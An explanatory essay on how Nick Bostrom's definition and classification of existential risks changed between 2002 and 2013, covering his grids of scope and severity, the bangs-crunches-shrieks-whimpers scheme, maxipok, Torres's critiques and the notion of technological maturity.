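# How Nick Bostrom's Classification of Existential Risks Changed Between 2002 and 2013

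## Existential risk and how it was set apart from other risks

An existential risk is one that threatens to end Earth-originating intelligent life or to destroy its potential permanently and drastically. The philosopher Nick Bostrom introduced the concept in the early 2000s, and it is now central to a small field of research on human extinction and other ways the long-term future could go irreversibly wrong. In 2002 Bostrom classified these risks as bangs, crunches, shrieks and whimpers. In 2013 he replaced those classes with human extinction, permanent stagnation, flawed realization and subsequent ruination. His criteria for which risks counted as existential also changed slightly.

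### The two papers

Bostrom first presented the 2002 scheme in a talk in April 2001 in Palo Alto, California, at a gathering of the Foresight Institute, a nonprofit concerned mainly with nanotechnology. He then posted a longer version for comment. In *Paper Analyzes Human Extinction Scenarios*, a short notice on the institute's website, he gave his aim as a better view of the "threat picture". The article, *Existential Risks*, came out in March 2002 in the *Journal of Evolution and Technology*, while Bostrom was in the philosophy department at Yale. In it, he complained that scholars had done more work on the dung fly than on this subject, and he thought it misguided to put the chance of an existential disaster below 25 per cent (Bostrom, 2002).

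By 2013 Bostrom was directing the Future of Humanity Institute, a research centre at Oxford that ran from 2005 to 2024. In February of that year, the journal *Global Policy* published his paper *Existential Risk Prevention as Global Priority*, which offered "an improved classification scheme". Bostrom addressed it to policymakers and listed the policy implications before the argument.

### The definition

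In 2002 Bostrom defined an existential risk as one that, if realized, would either wipe out Earth-originating intelligent life or "permanently and drastically curtail its potential". He therefore excluded disasters from which humanity could eventually recover, such as a world war fought with conventional weapons or a Nazi-style empire lasting ten years. Even a global dark age would not count if it eventually ended.

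"Earth-originating intelligent life" is wider than the human species. Bostrom (2013) explained in *Existential Risks FAQ* that it would not necessarily be a catastrophe if humans evolved into something else or intelligent machines took their place, though it might be if the new beings had far worse lives. In the 2013 paper he uses "humanity" as shorthand for this wider group because, in his view, a biological species is not what people have reason to value.

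Bostrom judges risk by the evidence available at the time. Before the first atomic test, some scientists worried that the explosion might ignite the atmosphere. Physicists now know this was impossible, but Bostrom counts the test as the first man-made existential risk because nobody could be certain beforehand.

The wording of the definition changed twice. In *Global Catastrophic Risks* (2008), Bostrom and his co-editor, the astronomer Milan Cirkovic, wrote of a permanent and drastic reduction in "quality of life" compared with what would otherwise have been possible. In 2013 Bostrom went back to "potential" and added two qualifiers. Extinction now had to be "premature", meaning before technological maturity, a level of productivity and control over nature close to the feasible maximum. The potential had to be "for desirable future development". Under this wording, a civilization that realized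 a good part of its potential and then died with the cooling universe would not have suffered an existential catastrophe. Bostrom calls such endings "existential successes". The word "desirable" makes the definition depend on a value judgement, and later writers have argued over what "potential" should cover.

### Why an outcome with survivors can count

Many people use "existential risk" to mean only the risk of extinction. The philosopher Phil Torres, now Émile P. Torres, found this usage on the website of the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk at Cambridge and, in places, in Bostrom's own writing. In *Problems with Defining an Existential Risk*, Torres (2015) argued that extinction and existential catastrophe can each occur without the other. For example, a species that evolves into a better one has gone extinct without any disaster.

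Bostrom justifies the broader usage by analogy with individuals. In the 2002 paper he calls an outcome "terminal" for a person if it kills them or irreversibly takes away most of their chance at the life they hoped for. His examples are death, permanent severe brain injury and a lifetime prison sentence. In the *FAQ* he extends the analogy to the species, comparing a permanent and drastic loss of humankind's potential to life imprisonment or severe brain damage for one person.

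To show that such an outcome is anywhere near as bad as extinction, Bostrom needs more than an analogy. He needs a premise about where most of the value lies, and he takes it from the philosopher Derek Parfit, who compared peace, a nuclear war that kills 99 per cent of the world's people, and a war that kills everyone. Most people think the larger gap is between peace and the 99 per cent war. Parfit thought the gap between the two wars was much greater, because only the war that kills everyone also prevents everything that would have come later. Bostrom estimates the size of that loss by supposing that Earth stays habitable for another billion years and can sustain a billion people at a time. That makes 10¹⁸ years of human life, or about 10¹⁶ lives of a century each, which is more than a million times the number of people alive today. His figures are far larger when he allows for settlement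 in space or for minds that run on computers.

If nearly all the value lies in that future, it matters much less whether people survive its loss. On this basis, Torres (2015) argued against Parfit's framing in *A New Typology of Risks*. A totalitarian regime with permanent control of the whole world could prevent worthwhile future lives as effectively as annihilation, so the gap between peace and the worst survivable disasters may be as great as the one Parfit pointed to.

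The step depends on some contestable ethical assumptions, which Bostrom lists: a life usually has positive value, the values of separate lives add up, and it makes no difference when a life occurs or whether the person already exists. A reader who gives little weight to people who may never be born will still think extinction terrible, mainly because of the deaths of people now living, but may see little wrong with a comfortable society that never develops further. Bostrom and Cirkovic conceded in 2008 that how much worse an existential catastrophe is than a lesser one depends very sensitively on the weight given to possible future persons.

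### What the category was for

Bostrom set existential risks apart partly for practical reasons. In *Existential Risks*, he argued that ordinary risk management relies on trial and error, but no one gets to learn from an existential disaster. Institutions and moral habits developed in response to floods, epidemics and wars, which people have lived through many times. Protection against existential risk is also a global public good. Everyone benefits no matter who pays, so each country has a reason to leave the expense to others.

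The other part was a rule of conduct. Bostrom called it maxipok: maximize the probability of an "OK outcome", where an outcome is OK if it avoids existential catastrophe. He offered it as a rule of thumb for people acting out of concern for humankind as a whole, and said in both papers that there are other moral ends. He also set it against maximin, the rule of choosing the act with the best worst case. No one can exclude the possibility that some cosmic event will destroy the Earth tomorrow, so the worst case is the same whatever anyone does, and maximin would tell everybody to start partying. Maxipok directs effort at the part of the probability that people can change. On the conservative figure of 10¹⁶ lives, Bostrom calculates that cutting existential risk by one millionth of a percentage point is worth at least a hundred million lives. (The *FAQ* of the same year has ten billion, which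 is a slip.)

Maxipok divides all possible futures into those with an existential catastrophe and those without one, which count as OK outcomes. The definition of existential risk therefore determines what the rule tells people to prevent. A nuclear exchange between India and Pakistan is compatible with an OK outcome because Bostrom does not think it would permanently thwart humankind's potential, but a peaceful world that can never advance is not an OK outcome. This is why he wanted classes beyond extinction. He remarked in 2013 that most discussion until then had dealt exclusively with extinction, and he introduced the new scheme to draw attention to the "full spectrum". Somebody who follows maxipok with only extinction in mind would accept a permanent world tyranny as an OK outcome, and might even help to build one for safety.

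### Three grids

Bostrom distinguished existential risks from other risks with a diagram, which he redrew twice. One axis shows a risk's scope, the size of the population it would affect. The other shows how badly it would affect them, which he first called intensity and later severity. The diagram leaves out probability, which would need a third axis.

| Grid | Scope | Intensity or severity | Existential risks | An example from another cell | Ageing |
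|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2002 | personal, local, global | endurable, terminal | global and terminal | genocide (local, terminal) | not listed; global and terminal by the definitions |
| 2008 | personal, local, global, trans-generational | imperceptible, endurable, terminal | trans-generational and terminal | Spanish flu (global, endurable) | global and terminal, with a question mark |
| 2013 | personal, local, global, trans-generational, pan-generational | imperceptible, endurable, crushing | pan-generational and crushing | dark age (trans-generational, endurable) | trans-generational and crushing |

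The 2002 grid has six cells. A stolen car is personal and endurable, a recession in one country is local and endurable, and the thinning of the ozone layer is global and endurable. Bostrom marks the cell for global and terminal risks with an X and defines existential risks as the risks that belong in that cell.

Ageing is a hard case for the 2002 classification, which treats risks that are both global and terminal as existential. Ageing affects people everywhere and kills everyone who does not die of something else first, so it seems to meet both conditions, though Bostrom did not place it on his grid. Yet humankind survives it, because children replace their parents, and the species keeps whatever prospects it had. The problem arises because Bostrom defined intensity by the harm to each individual, while an existential catastrophe happens to humankind as a whole. He did write that a global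 risk affects humankind "and our successors", but that does not help, because the successors age as well.

Torres suspects that this puzzle prompted the 2008 revision. Bostrom and Cirkovic added a trans-generational row for risks that affect all possible future generations as well as the present one, and moved existential risks up into it. They put ageing one row below, in the global row, with a question mark, presumably because ageing will harm every later generation too if nobody ever finds a remedy. They also added a column for imperceptible harms, such as the loss of one hair.

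The grid was larger because the book covered "global catastrophic risks", a loose term for risks of serious harm on a global scale. These risks fill four cells, being either global or trans-generational in scope and either endurable or terminal in intensity. Bostrom and Cirkovic gave rough thresholds. An earthquake that killed 10,000 people would not qualify, a pandemic that killed 10 million would, and they left the range between undecided. Existential risks became the trans-generational and terminal cell, the most severe of the four.

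In 2013 Bostrom split the top row of the grid in two. "Trans-generational" now means that a risk affects humanity for numerous generations, and "pan-generational" that it affects all, or almost all, future generations. Ageing moved to the trans-generational row and lost its question mark. That placement makes sense if one expects medicine to defeat ageing eventually. If it never did, ageing would belong in the existential cell, and Bostrom might not object, since he writes that permanently closing off the transformation of human biology could itself be an existential catastrophe. He had already moved towards this view in a note to the 2002 paper, where he wrote that if a large part of what is desirable about the future is that people now alive should share in it, the world's 150,000 deaths a day are part of an ongoing disaster that may be existential. He did not settle whether that condition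 holds.

The top severity is now called "crushing", which covers death as well as a permanent and drastic reduction in quality of life. The old name, "terminal", had meant much the same since 2002, but it sounds like death alone. The classification also moved humanity's recovery from intensity to scope. In 2002, a ten-year global tyranny was endurable because humanity would recover. The 2013 grid puts "ephemeral global tyranny" in the crushing column and the global row. The regime ruins the lives of the people under it, but it is not an existential catastrophe because later generations escape.

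The axes in both 2008 and 2013 include two categories in parentheses beyond the ordinary ones, "cosmic" scope and "hellish" severity. A risk of cosmic scope would destroy the capacity of the whole reachable universe to produce intelligent or self-aware beings, not only the future of life from Earth. Hellish severity covers conditions worse than death, such as extreme and permanent slavery or mind control (the 2008 example) or a horrible incurable disease (the 2013 example). In a note to the 2013 paper, Bostrom calls both categories conceptual possibilities but does not explore them.

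### Torres's objection to the scope axis

In early 2015 Torres published two short essays on the 2008 grid, mainly criticizing its scope axis. Personal, local and global measure how widely a harm spreads in space, but trans-generational also measures how long it lasts. Because the axis mixes these two measurements, some risks don't fit any cell. Torres gives the example of a survivable germline mutation, a genetic change that parents pass on to their children. At first it affects one person, mildly enough to be endurable, but it can persist down the generations indefinitely, and the grid has no cell for a harm that is both personal and trans-generational. The bombing of Hiroshima doesn't fit either, because it was local but affected several generations.

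Torres proposed classifying risks by spatial scope, temporal scope and intensity. An existential risk is global, trans-generational and terminal, though Torres was willing to include the worst disasters that leave survivors. Ageing is global and terminal, but it is not an existential risk because it is "generational", meaning that it affects every individual but not the population as a whole.

The 2013 grid answers this objection only in part. Torres set the pan-generational row aside in a footnote, allowing that it might be warranted. The row does separate harms that last for many generations from harms that last forever, which used to share a row. But time still enters only in the rows above global, and the germline mutation still has no obvious place. Bostrom could reply that he defines scope as the size of the population at risk, not as geographic extent. On that reading, the rows are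 rough bands of population size, and a family that carries a mutation is a small "distinct group" and so counts as local.

Genocide is a problem for that answer, because all three grids list it as local. A genocide that wipes out a people also prevents all of that people's descendants from being born, and over enough centuries they might outnumber everyone alive today. Counting everyone affected across time could therefore rank such a genocide above a disaster that struck the whole world for one generation. The existential category avoids this problem because a harm that reaches all of humanity in every future generation ranks highest on either measure.

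## The 2002 classes: bangs, crunches, shrieks and whimpers

Bostrom took the names of his four classes from a poem and a book on physics, but he did not use the words in their physical sense. In a note he cites the closing lines of T. S. Eliot's "The Hollow Men" (1925), where the world ends "Not with a bang but a whimper", and the title of *Bangs, Crunches, Whimpers, and Shrieks* (1995), by the philosopher of physics John Earman. In a review, the philosopher Craig Callender (1998) described Earman's subject as the odd spacetimes that Einstein's general theory of relativity permits, such as those with singularities or time travel. In cosmology, the bang is how the universe began, a crunch is one way it might collapse, and a whimper is a mild singularity where the density of matter stays finite.

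T. S. Eliot's line "Not with a bang but a whimper" contrasts a loud end with a quiet one. Bostrom's definitions keep some of this contrast, since a bang is quick and a whimper is slow. He defines crunches and shrieks by how far humanity develops, regardless of speed.

### The four definitions

Bostrom uses "posthumanity" for a society of "technologically highly enhanced beings" whom people might one day become, with much longer lives and much greater physical and mental powers. Three of the four definitions depend on it:

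- A bang is the extinction of Earth-originating intelligent life in a "relatively sudden disaster", which may be an accident or "a deliberate act of destruction".
- In a crunch, human life continues "in some form", but humankind permanently loses the potential to develop into posthumanity.
- In a shriek, some form of posthumanity comes about, but it is "an extremely narrow band of what is possible and desirable".
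- In a whimper, a posthuman civilization arises and then changes "gradually but irrevocably", until the things we value have vanished or exist only to a minuscule fraction of the degree they might have.

The four classes differ in whether intelligent life survives, whether it becomes posthuman, and what happens if it does. In a bang, intelligent life dies out in a sudden disaster. In a crunch, it survives but never becomes posthuman. In a shriek, it becomes posthuman, but the new world realizes from the outset only a tiny part of what was possible. In a whimper, the posthuman world begins with broad prospects and gradually loses them. A whimper can also end in extinction, in which case it differs from a bang only in being slower.

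Each definition contains a judgement about value. Bostrom admits this most openly for shrieks. He says nobody can tell which scenarios belong there without knowing what is "desirable", though he thinks a few would qualify on most reasonable views. The definition of whimpers refers to "the things we value", and a crunch is a disaster only if posthumanity is worth reaching. Even the definition of bangs assumes that being alive is not worse than the alternative. Bostrom spells this out when discussing the idea that humankind might one day become "illuminated" and commit collective suicide. If it really were better not to exist, as Schopenhauer argued, extinction would not be an existential disaster. Bostrom counts collective suicide by mistake as an existential risk, though he thinks its probability is extremely slight.

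Bostrom's test for a shriek is how much of the possible good a posthuman world contains. A world whose inhabitants were all content would still be a shriek if it left out nearly everything that would have made the future worthwhile. Moore (2016), in a popular summary for the website Clearer Thinking, described shrieks differently, as results "undesirable for the vast majority of people".

Under Bostrom's definition of a crunch, a permanent failure to develop counts as an existential disaster. He concludes that a civilization cannot make itself safe by giving up technology. Without technology, he writes, the chance of avoiding existential risks would be nil.

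### The scenarios

Under each class Bostrom listed scenarios, 23 in all, including a catch-all in every list.

| Class | Scenarios, in Bostrom's order |
|---|---|
| Bangs (11) | deliberate misuse of nanotechnology; nuclear holocaust; we live in a simulation and it gets shut down; badly programmed superintelligence; genetically engineered biological agent; accidental misuse of nanotechnology ("gray goo"); something unforeseen; physics disasters; naturally occurring disease; asteroid or comet impact; runaway global warming |
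| Crunches (5) | resource depletion or ecological destruction; misguided world government or another static social equilibrium stops technological progress; "dysgenic" pressures; technological arrest; something unforeseen |
| Shrieks (4) | take-over by a transcending upload; flawed superintelligence; repressive totalitarian global regime; something unforeseen |
| Whimpers (3) | evolutionary development erodes our potential or even our core values; killed by an extraterrestrial civilization; something unforeseen |

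"Gray goo" is a mass of tiny self-copying robots that escape control and consume the living world. An upload is a mind transferred from a brain to a computer, and a transcending upload is one that keeps improving itself until it surpasses everyone else. "Dysgenic" pressures would select for people who have many children over people with intellectual talent. Technological arrest means that the transition to posthumanity proves too difficult.

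The classes are kinds of outcome, but most of the entries are causes, and one cause can have several outcomes. Nuclear holocaust is listed as a bang, although Bostrom says people might survive an all-out war and never rebuild, which would be a crunch. A misguided world government causes a crunch if it halts progress before posthumanity, and a similar regime that rules a posthuman world causes a shriek. A superintelligence with the wrong goals appears under both bangs and shrieks. The lists therefore show where Bostrom thought each danger was worth mentioning, and cannot be used to look up the class of a given danger.

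### How likely Bostrom thought they were

As a basis for discussion, Bostrom ranked the bangs roughly by how likely he thought each was to cause extinction, so the ranking combines the chance that an event happens with the chance that it kills everyone. Asteroid impact comes tenth. A body at least a kilometre across hits the Earth about once every 500,000 years, or one chance in 5,000 per century, but Bostrom thought extinction would probably take a larger one, between three and ten kilometres across. He ranked "something unforeseen" seventh, which means he thought extinction was more likely to come from a cause nobody had yet imagined than from a natural plague.

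Later in the paper, Bostrom adds that all four lists are ordered roughly by relative probability. In the three shorter lists, the entry for unforeseen risks comes last, which may be only a convention.

Bostrom described the probability of each class in words, not numbers. He thought crunches much less probable than bangs, and advised readers not to let crunches dominate their thinking unless technological and economic development slowed substantially. He gave shrieks "substantial probability" and thought strategic planning should take them into account. Among whimpers, he gave both evolutionary erosion and destruction by aliens "significant probability", but a few paragraphs later he called the chance of meeting aliens any time soon very small. These remarks are consistent only if most of the danger from aliens lies in the very distant future. He did not compare the probability of shrieks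 or whimpers with that of bangs.

Bostrom put the probability of an existential disaster, across all four classes, at no less than 25 per cent. He called this a "subjective opinion" and said that the best estimate might be considerably higher. He did not set a date by which the disaster would have to happen or divide the figure among the classes. His argument for taking the subject seriously does not depend on the figure, since he thought so much was at stake that even a probability of about 1 per cent would justify the attention.

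He described two ways to reach such an estimate. The direct way is to assign a probability to each specific failure, add these up, and subtract the total from one, which leaves the chance of creating a posthuman world. The indirect way is to look for general facts about humanity's situation that constrain the answer, without guessing about particular technologies.

Astronomers have found no sign of life elsewhere, so there must be at least one extremely improbable step between an Earth-like planet and a civilization that visibly colonizes space. The economist Robin Hanson named this the Great Filter. The absence of such signs is no cause for alarm if humanity has already passed the filter, but otherwise it suggests that civilizations at roughly our stage nearly always fail. Bostrom thought the evolutionary record was consistent with a filter in the past, because several early steps, such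 as the origin of the first self-replicators, could have been improbable enough. He thought that discovering independently evolved life on another planet would be bad news, especially if it were multicellular, because it would make those early steps seem more likely.

This evidence applies more strongly to some classes than to others, though Bostrom does not say so. A future filter has to stop civilizations from spreading visibly through space. Bangs and crunches would do that. A shriek need not, because a posthuman world with very narrow aims might still colonize galaxies, and neither need a whimper that consists of a race to colonize. The absence of visible civilizations is therefore a reason to fear early failure, but a much weaker reason to fear futures that go wrong after posthumanity is reached.

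Bostrom's simulation argument points more towards failures of that later kind. He argued that people who believe they do not live in a simulation must accept either that humanity is almost certain never to become posthuman, or that almost all posthuman civilizations lack individuals who run large numbers of simulations of their ancestors. He took this to lower the probability of a posthuman world with many free individuals who have large resources and human-like motives.

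He also suspected that a "good-story bias" affects how people judge the scenarios. Films and novels need a plot, and humankind suddenly going extinct without warning makes a poor one. If people's sense of what is realistic comes partly from fiction, they will overestimate the likelihood of invasions that heroes can repel and underestimate that of duller disasters. Correcting for this bias would shift probability towards scenarios that are harder to turn into a story, and perhaps raise the total probability.

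In every class, the risks at the top of the list come from human activity. The exceptions Bostrom named were the end of a simulation (though human actions might prompt it), the catch-alls, asteroids and comets, and aliens. He added in a note that technological arrest is not, strictly speaking, something people cause. Humans have survived natural risks for hundreds of thousands of years, but he hesitated to dismiss those risks for that reason. Observers can only find themselves on a planet where their ancestors survived, however rare such planets are, so a long record of survival is weaker evidence of safety than it looks.

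### Gaps and overlaps

The direct method works only if it counts every disaster exactly once. Suppose all-out nuclear war had a 4 per cent chance of ending humanity's prospects. Counting the full 4 per cent under bangs, and again under crunches because there might be survivors, would subtract 8 percentage points from the chance of success. A disaster that fits no class would not be subtracted at all. The catch-all entries don't cover such a disaster, because each one includes only unknown causes of an outcome that already meets the definition of its class.

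A slow extinction before posthumanity fits none of the four classes. Suppose human fertility declines irreversibly and the last people die four centuries from now, no more capable than people are today. This is not a bang, because it is not sudden, or a crunch, because human life does not continue. It is also neither a shriek nor a whimper, because both require a posthuman civilization.

Bostrom mentions a gradual loss of fertility only among the hazards he left off the list of bangs, along with supernovae, supervolcanoes, air pollution and several others. He left them off because they seemed too unlikely to cause a global terminal disaster, and he does not object that a loss of fertility would be too slow. In the same passage he considers whether people might choose to stop having children, as the Voluntary Human Extinction Movement hopes, which would take a lifetime to end the species.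 Runaway global warming, which is on the list, might not be quick either. He seems to have classed every extinction of present-day humanity as a bang, with little regard for its pace.

The word "relatively" could let Bostrom count a slow extinction as a bang, since four centuries is a short time beside the age of the species. But if "relatively sudden" can mean centuries, it no longer tells the reader much about how a bang happens. The alternative is to call a slow extinction a crunch, since human life continues for a while after its potential has gone. However, Bostrom never says how long life must continue. Requiring it to continue for ever would be too strict, since people who never get beyond their present abilities and never leave the Earth will die out when the planet becomes uninhabitable. Without a minimum duration, a handful of survivors who last ten years in a bunker would turn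 a bang into a crunch.

Bostrom also defines bangs by the fate of Earth-originating intelligent life but crunches by the fate of humankind. If humans died out and left intelligent successors who never became more capable than people are now, neither definition would strictly apply.

Bostrom's definition of a bang mentions no stage of development, so by its wording the sudden destruction of a posthuman civilization is a bang, as the extinction of humanity in 2002 would have been. One of his own entries allows for this, because if humanity lives in a simulation, the simulation may be shut down at any time, including after people have become posthuman. Extinction in 2002 would have been a much greater loss, however, since it would have prevented the entire posthuman future, while the later disaster might come after a million good years.

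In 2002 Bostrom made an exception for a civilization that exhausts the resources of the universe after realizing a good part of its potential, and he added that such an ending may be the best we can hope for. This ending still fits his wording for a whimper, since everything of value disappears gradually and irrevocably. His definitions did not take account of what a civilization had already achieved until 2013, when he required extinction to be "premature". The exception also confused at least one reader, Moore, who described whimpers as "essentially the best-case existential threat scenarios" and gave the exhaustion of a galaxy's resources as an illustration, although Bostrom had ruled that ending out and called the evolutionary whimper a "weighty concern".

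Conquest by aliens is the oddest placement. Bostrom imagines that humanity has become an intergalactic civilization and meets a hostile one with better technology. He counts this as a whimper because humanity's civilization would be so large that conquering or destroying it would take a relatively long time. The scenario doesn't otherwise resemble a whimper. Bostrom defines a whimper as a civilization that "evolves in a direction" towards losing what it values, but this one would be flourishing until it was attacked.

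The aliens might also destroy the civilization by accident, if one of their physics experiments made the vacuum of space collapse into a lower energy state. The collapse would spread at the speed of light and tear apart all matter in its path. It would cross the Earth in about four hundredths of a second and the galaxy in about 100,000 years. Bostrom lists the same event under bangs, as a possible result of human experiments with particle accelerators. For the people on any one planet, the end would be equally abrupt in both cases, and no warning could reach them first. The alien version is a whimper only because the civilization would by then occupy many planets and take much longer to destroy.

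Alien conquest counts as a whimper mostly by elimination. A bang must be sudden, a crunch must come before posthumanity, and a shriek must be narrow from the beginning, so a posthuman civilization that starts well and ends slowly can only be a whimper, whatever the cause. The next table, which is not Bostrom's, sets out the possibilities and places them according to the wording of his definitions.

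| | Sudden extinction | Slow extinction | Life continues, most potential lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Posthumanity not reached | bang | no class | crunch |
| Posthumanity reached | bang | whimper | shriek if narrow from the start, whimper if it decays |

Bostrom sorted risks by the stage that intelligent life has reached and the speed of its end, but he did not apply both criteria to every class. He used stage to separate crunches from shrieks but not to define bangs, and speed to separate bangs from whimpers but not to define crunches. As a result, a slow extinction before posthumanity fits none of the four classes. A scheme based only on stage would have a place for it, but would also group the sudden and slow destruction of a posthuman civilization together.

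The line between shrieks and whimpers is hard to draw for another reason. Bostrom warns that near-term choices may put humanity on a track that leads inevitably to an evolutionary whimper. If so, the potential is lost when the track becomes inescapable, which could be before the posthuman civilization exists. That civilization's early centuries might be splendid, but its long-run prospects would have been as poor from the start as those of a shriek. The good things would disappear gradually, but the loss of potential, which makes the outcome an existential disaster, may happen all at once and go unnoticed.

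Many more outcomes can count as shrieks, depending on what "desirable" means. Bostrom's remark on the world's daily deaths assumes that people now alive should share in the future. Under that condition, a long enough delay is also a shriek. Without a breakthrough in life extension, or the widespread freezing of the dead in the hope of reviving them, even a smooth transition to a fully developed posthuman world eighty years later would be a major existential risk. He therefore qualifies his claim that a temporary global dark age is endurable by referring readers to the section on shrieks.

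### What the scheme had in its favour

People used the classes despite these faults. The names are memorable, and each came with concrete dangers. Moore praised the "poetic flair" of the scheme and thought it showed how broad the question of existential risk is. Showing this breadth had been much of the point, since many readers in 2002 would have thought only of bangs. The named scenarios also gave Bostrom a basis for recommendations that do not follow from the definition of an existential risk alone, such as more money for mapping asteroids, a public watchdog to review hazardous physics experiments in advance, and better monitoring of epidemics.

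Sorting by speed also had some practical use, because it drew attention to how early people have to act, which a scheme that recorded only the stage at which things go wrong would not bring out. Even a slow disaster may require early action. Bostrom pointed out that an evolutionary whimper might be impossible to halt once under way, so the only feasible defence may be to prevent it from starting. Hostile aliens can be left to later generations, since nobody can do anything about them now. Both cases are whimpers, so placing a risk in that class does not settle how soon people must act.

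The 2002 classes also remained in use in some places after Bostrom replaced them in 2013. The *Existential risk* entry on the wiki of the Alignment Forum, a discussion site for AI safety researchers, explains the subject through bangs, crunches, shrieks and whimpers, with many of Bostrom's examples. It makes one small correction to the definition of a bang, allowing the sudden extinction to have "any cause". Bostrom had required an accident or a deliberate act, which is an awkward description of a natural plague.

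## From posthumanity to technological maturity

Three of the four classes of 2002 depend on posthumanity, so anyone who doubts that people ought to become posthuman has reason to doubt most of the scheme. By 2013 Bostrom had replaced posthumanity with technological maturity and based the new classes on it. He made the change gradually, and the main intermediate step was a general essay on humanity's long-term future.

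### Posthumanity as the yardstick

In 2002 Bostrom described his society of enhanced beings only in a note, which refers readers to *The Transhumanist FAQ*, a guide to the movement that wants people to use technology to extend their abilities and lifespans. In *Transhumanist Values* (2005), which he had drafted by 2001, Bostrom wrote that transhumanists see human nature as "a half-baked beginning" that people can learn to remould. His standard in 2002 was therefore a kind of being, and it came from a movement with views about which kind is better.

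By this standard, remaining human forever is a disaster even if nothing else goes wrong. If the transition to posthumanity proved too hard to engineer, and ten billion people lived peaceful, comfortable lives at roughly today's level for a hundred million years, this would be a crunch under Bostrom's entry for "technological arrest". A nuclear war whose few survivors never got beyond the stone age would belong to the same class.

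The entry also has a logical difficulty. A crunch thwarts humankind's potential to become posthuman, but if the transition was impossible from the start, there was no potential to thwart. Bostrom did not make clear whether "potential" means what humankind could in fact achieve or what it might achieve, as far as anyone now knows.

### "The Future of Humanity"

Bostrom circulated a complete draft of the intermediate essay in 2007, and it came out two years later in a collection on the philosophy of technology. Bostrom (2009), in *The Future of Humanity*, sorted futures instead of risks. He wanted to know which basic features of the human condition will last, because decisions about climate, nuclear waste and research funding already rest on unstated assumptions about this. He described four families of scenarios:

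- Extinction: the human species dies out and leaves no replacement or continuation.
- Recurrent collapse: global civilization falls and recovers again and again.
- Plateau: technological development levels off for good, either near the present level or somewhat above it.
- Posthumanity: development continues until it changes the human condition radically.

Judging from the definitions, extinction matches the bangs of 2002, while recurrent collapse and plateau would both be crunches. Shrieks and whimpers have no counterpart, because Bostrom did not divide posthumanity into good and bad versions. He was asking what may happen, and mostly left aside how good it would be. He avoided the word "progress" because he thought growing technological capability need not make things better.

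The meaning of "posthuman" had also changed. A society now qualified if it had any one of several features: more than a trillion people, a life expectancy above 500 years, a large share of people with cognitive abilities more than two standard deviations above the present human maximum, near-complete control over what most people perceive most of the time, or psychological suffering that is rare. Any other change of similar size also counted. On this definition, more than a trillion ordinary people living in space habitats would be posthuman because of their number alone. Bostrom admitted that the list was vague and arbitrary. He explained that he did not require any change to human nature because what mattered for his purpose was a level of technological or economic development.

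The essay also contains an early form of one of the 2013 qualifiers. In a passage on extinction, Bostrom describes an existential disaster as the loss of potential "for future desirable development".

### The Technological Completion Conjecture

Bostrom defines technology as all the useful information that people can pass on through culture, so language and double-entry bookkeeping count along with tractors. His Technological Completion Conjecture is that people will eventually obtain every important basic capability that some possible technology could provide, unless scientific and technological effort effectively ceases. He compares research to pouring sand into a large box. Where people pour determines where the first piles form, but the whole box will fill if they keep pouring. On this view, funding decisions affect when a capability arrives but not whether it does.

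Bostrom named two ways the conjecture could be false. A technology might be physically possible but too difficult to develop with any amount of effort. Or people might be able to develop it but never do so, even though research continues elsewhere. He also allowed that someone could accept the conjecture and still expect research to stop. Even if the conjecture is true, it does not settle whether or how people will use their capabilities.

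The conjecture gives technological development a natural end point, the full box. Bostrom's 2013 definition of technological maturity does not mention the conjecture but describes a state close to that end point.

### Why endless collapse and a permanent plateau are hard to explain

If research will, unless something stops it, eventually produce every important technology that is possible, then any future in which humanity survives without reaching technological maturity needs an explanation. In 2002 Bostrom thought that survivors of a collapse might never rebuild, because earlier generations would have used up the easily available coal, oil and minerals. By the time of *The Future of Humanity*, he found it hard to think of a plausible collapse that people would survive but could never recover from.

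If they do recover, the next civilization either lasts or collapses too. For the cycle to continue indefinitely, the cause must be strong enough to bring down every advanced civilization, including those that have learned from earlier failures, but never strong enough to kill everyone. Bad luck or bad policy would not be enough, because some civilization would eventually avoid it. Bostrom concluded that the scenario needs "a carefully calibrated homeostatic mechanism", something like a thermostat that keeps civilization within a narrow range.

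The cycle is also less likely to last over longer periods. If each round has the same chance *p* of ending it, through extinction or a breakthrough, the chance that it survives *n* rounds is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. With *p* at 1 per cent, the chance is about 37 per cent after 100 rounds and less than 1 per cent after 500. The cycle has a chance of lasting for ever only if *p* shrinks towards zero fast enough from one round to the next, and Bostrom saw no reason why it should.

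Bostrom thought a plateau at today's level was implausible because humanity would have reached its final condition during the fastest change in its recorded history. He calculated that if the growth rate of the previous half-century continued, the world would be seven times richer in 2050 than in 2007, and almost fifty times richer by 2100.

A somewhat higher plateau would still need a cause, and the laws of physics do not seem to provide one. Technological difficulty usually only delays progress, since people can work through a long series of manageable steps given enough time. It would be a lasting barrier only if every route to a posthuman condition, including biotechnology, nanotechnology and artificial intelligence, required systems so complex and so intolerant of error that nobody could build them by trial and error or test their parts separately.

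Humanity might instead decide to stop. Bostrom asked how such a decision could reach every country and underground movement and hold for tens of thousands of years. He also noted that a regime that enforced it through mind control or intensive surveillance might change people's lives so much that the result would itself count as posthuman.

This complication creates a problem for the 2002 scheme, where one of the crunches is a world government that blocks progress and keeps power by such means. If those means made the society posthuman, it would not be a crunch, because humankind would have reached the condition that the government was supposed to prevent. The criterion of technological maturity avoids this problem. However strange its inhabitants' lives have become, the society has stagnated because it remains far below the feasible maximum.

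Bostrom thought a plateau would be more likely to last than a cycle of collapses, because a very stable political system could prevent change. He still considered it unlikely, and less likely the longer the period. His plausibility arguments rely on a few centuries of rapid growth. A sceptic could object that this is thin evidence about the next hundred thousand years, and that nobody has ever observed a civilization near its technological ceiling. In 2013, Bostrom kept both scenarios as subclasses of permanent stagnation.

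Bostrom announced the new classes before he published them in a journal. He promised "an improved classification scheme" in two 2011 working papers, *The concept of existential risk* and *Existential risk prevention as the most important task for humanity*. The second has the same abstract, word for word, as the 2013 article, but the article's title is more modest, with "global priority" in place of "the most important task for humanity".

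### Technological maturity

Bostrom defines technological maturity as having capabilities for productivity and control over nature close to the feasible maximum, meaning what could be attained given unlimited time and no catastrophe that prevents it. He gives examples but no threshold. A mature civilization could presumably colonize space on a large scale with von Neumann probes, which are automated spacecraft that make copies of themselves. It could also redesign human biology, and build extremely powerful computers to emulate whole human brains or create entirely artificial minds that are sentient and superintelligent. Bostrom adds that it might have other capabilities that nobody today can fully imagine.

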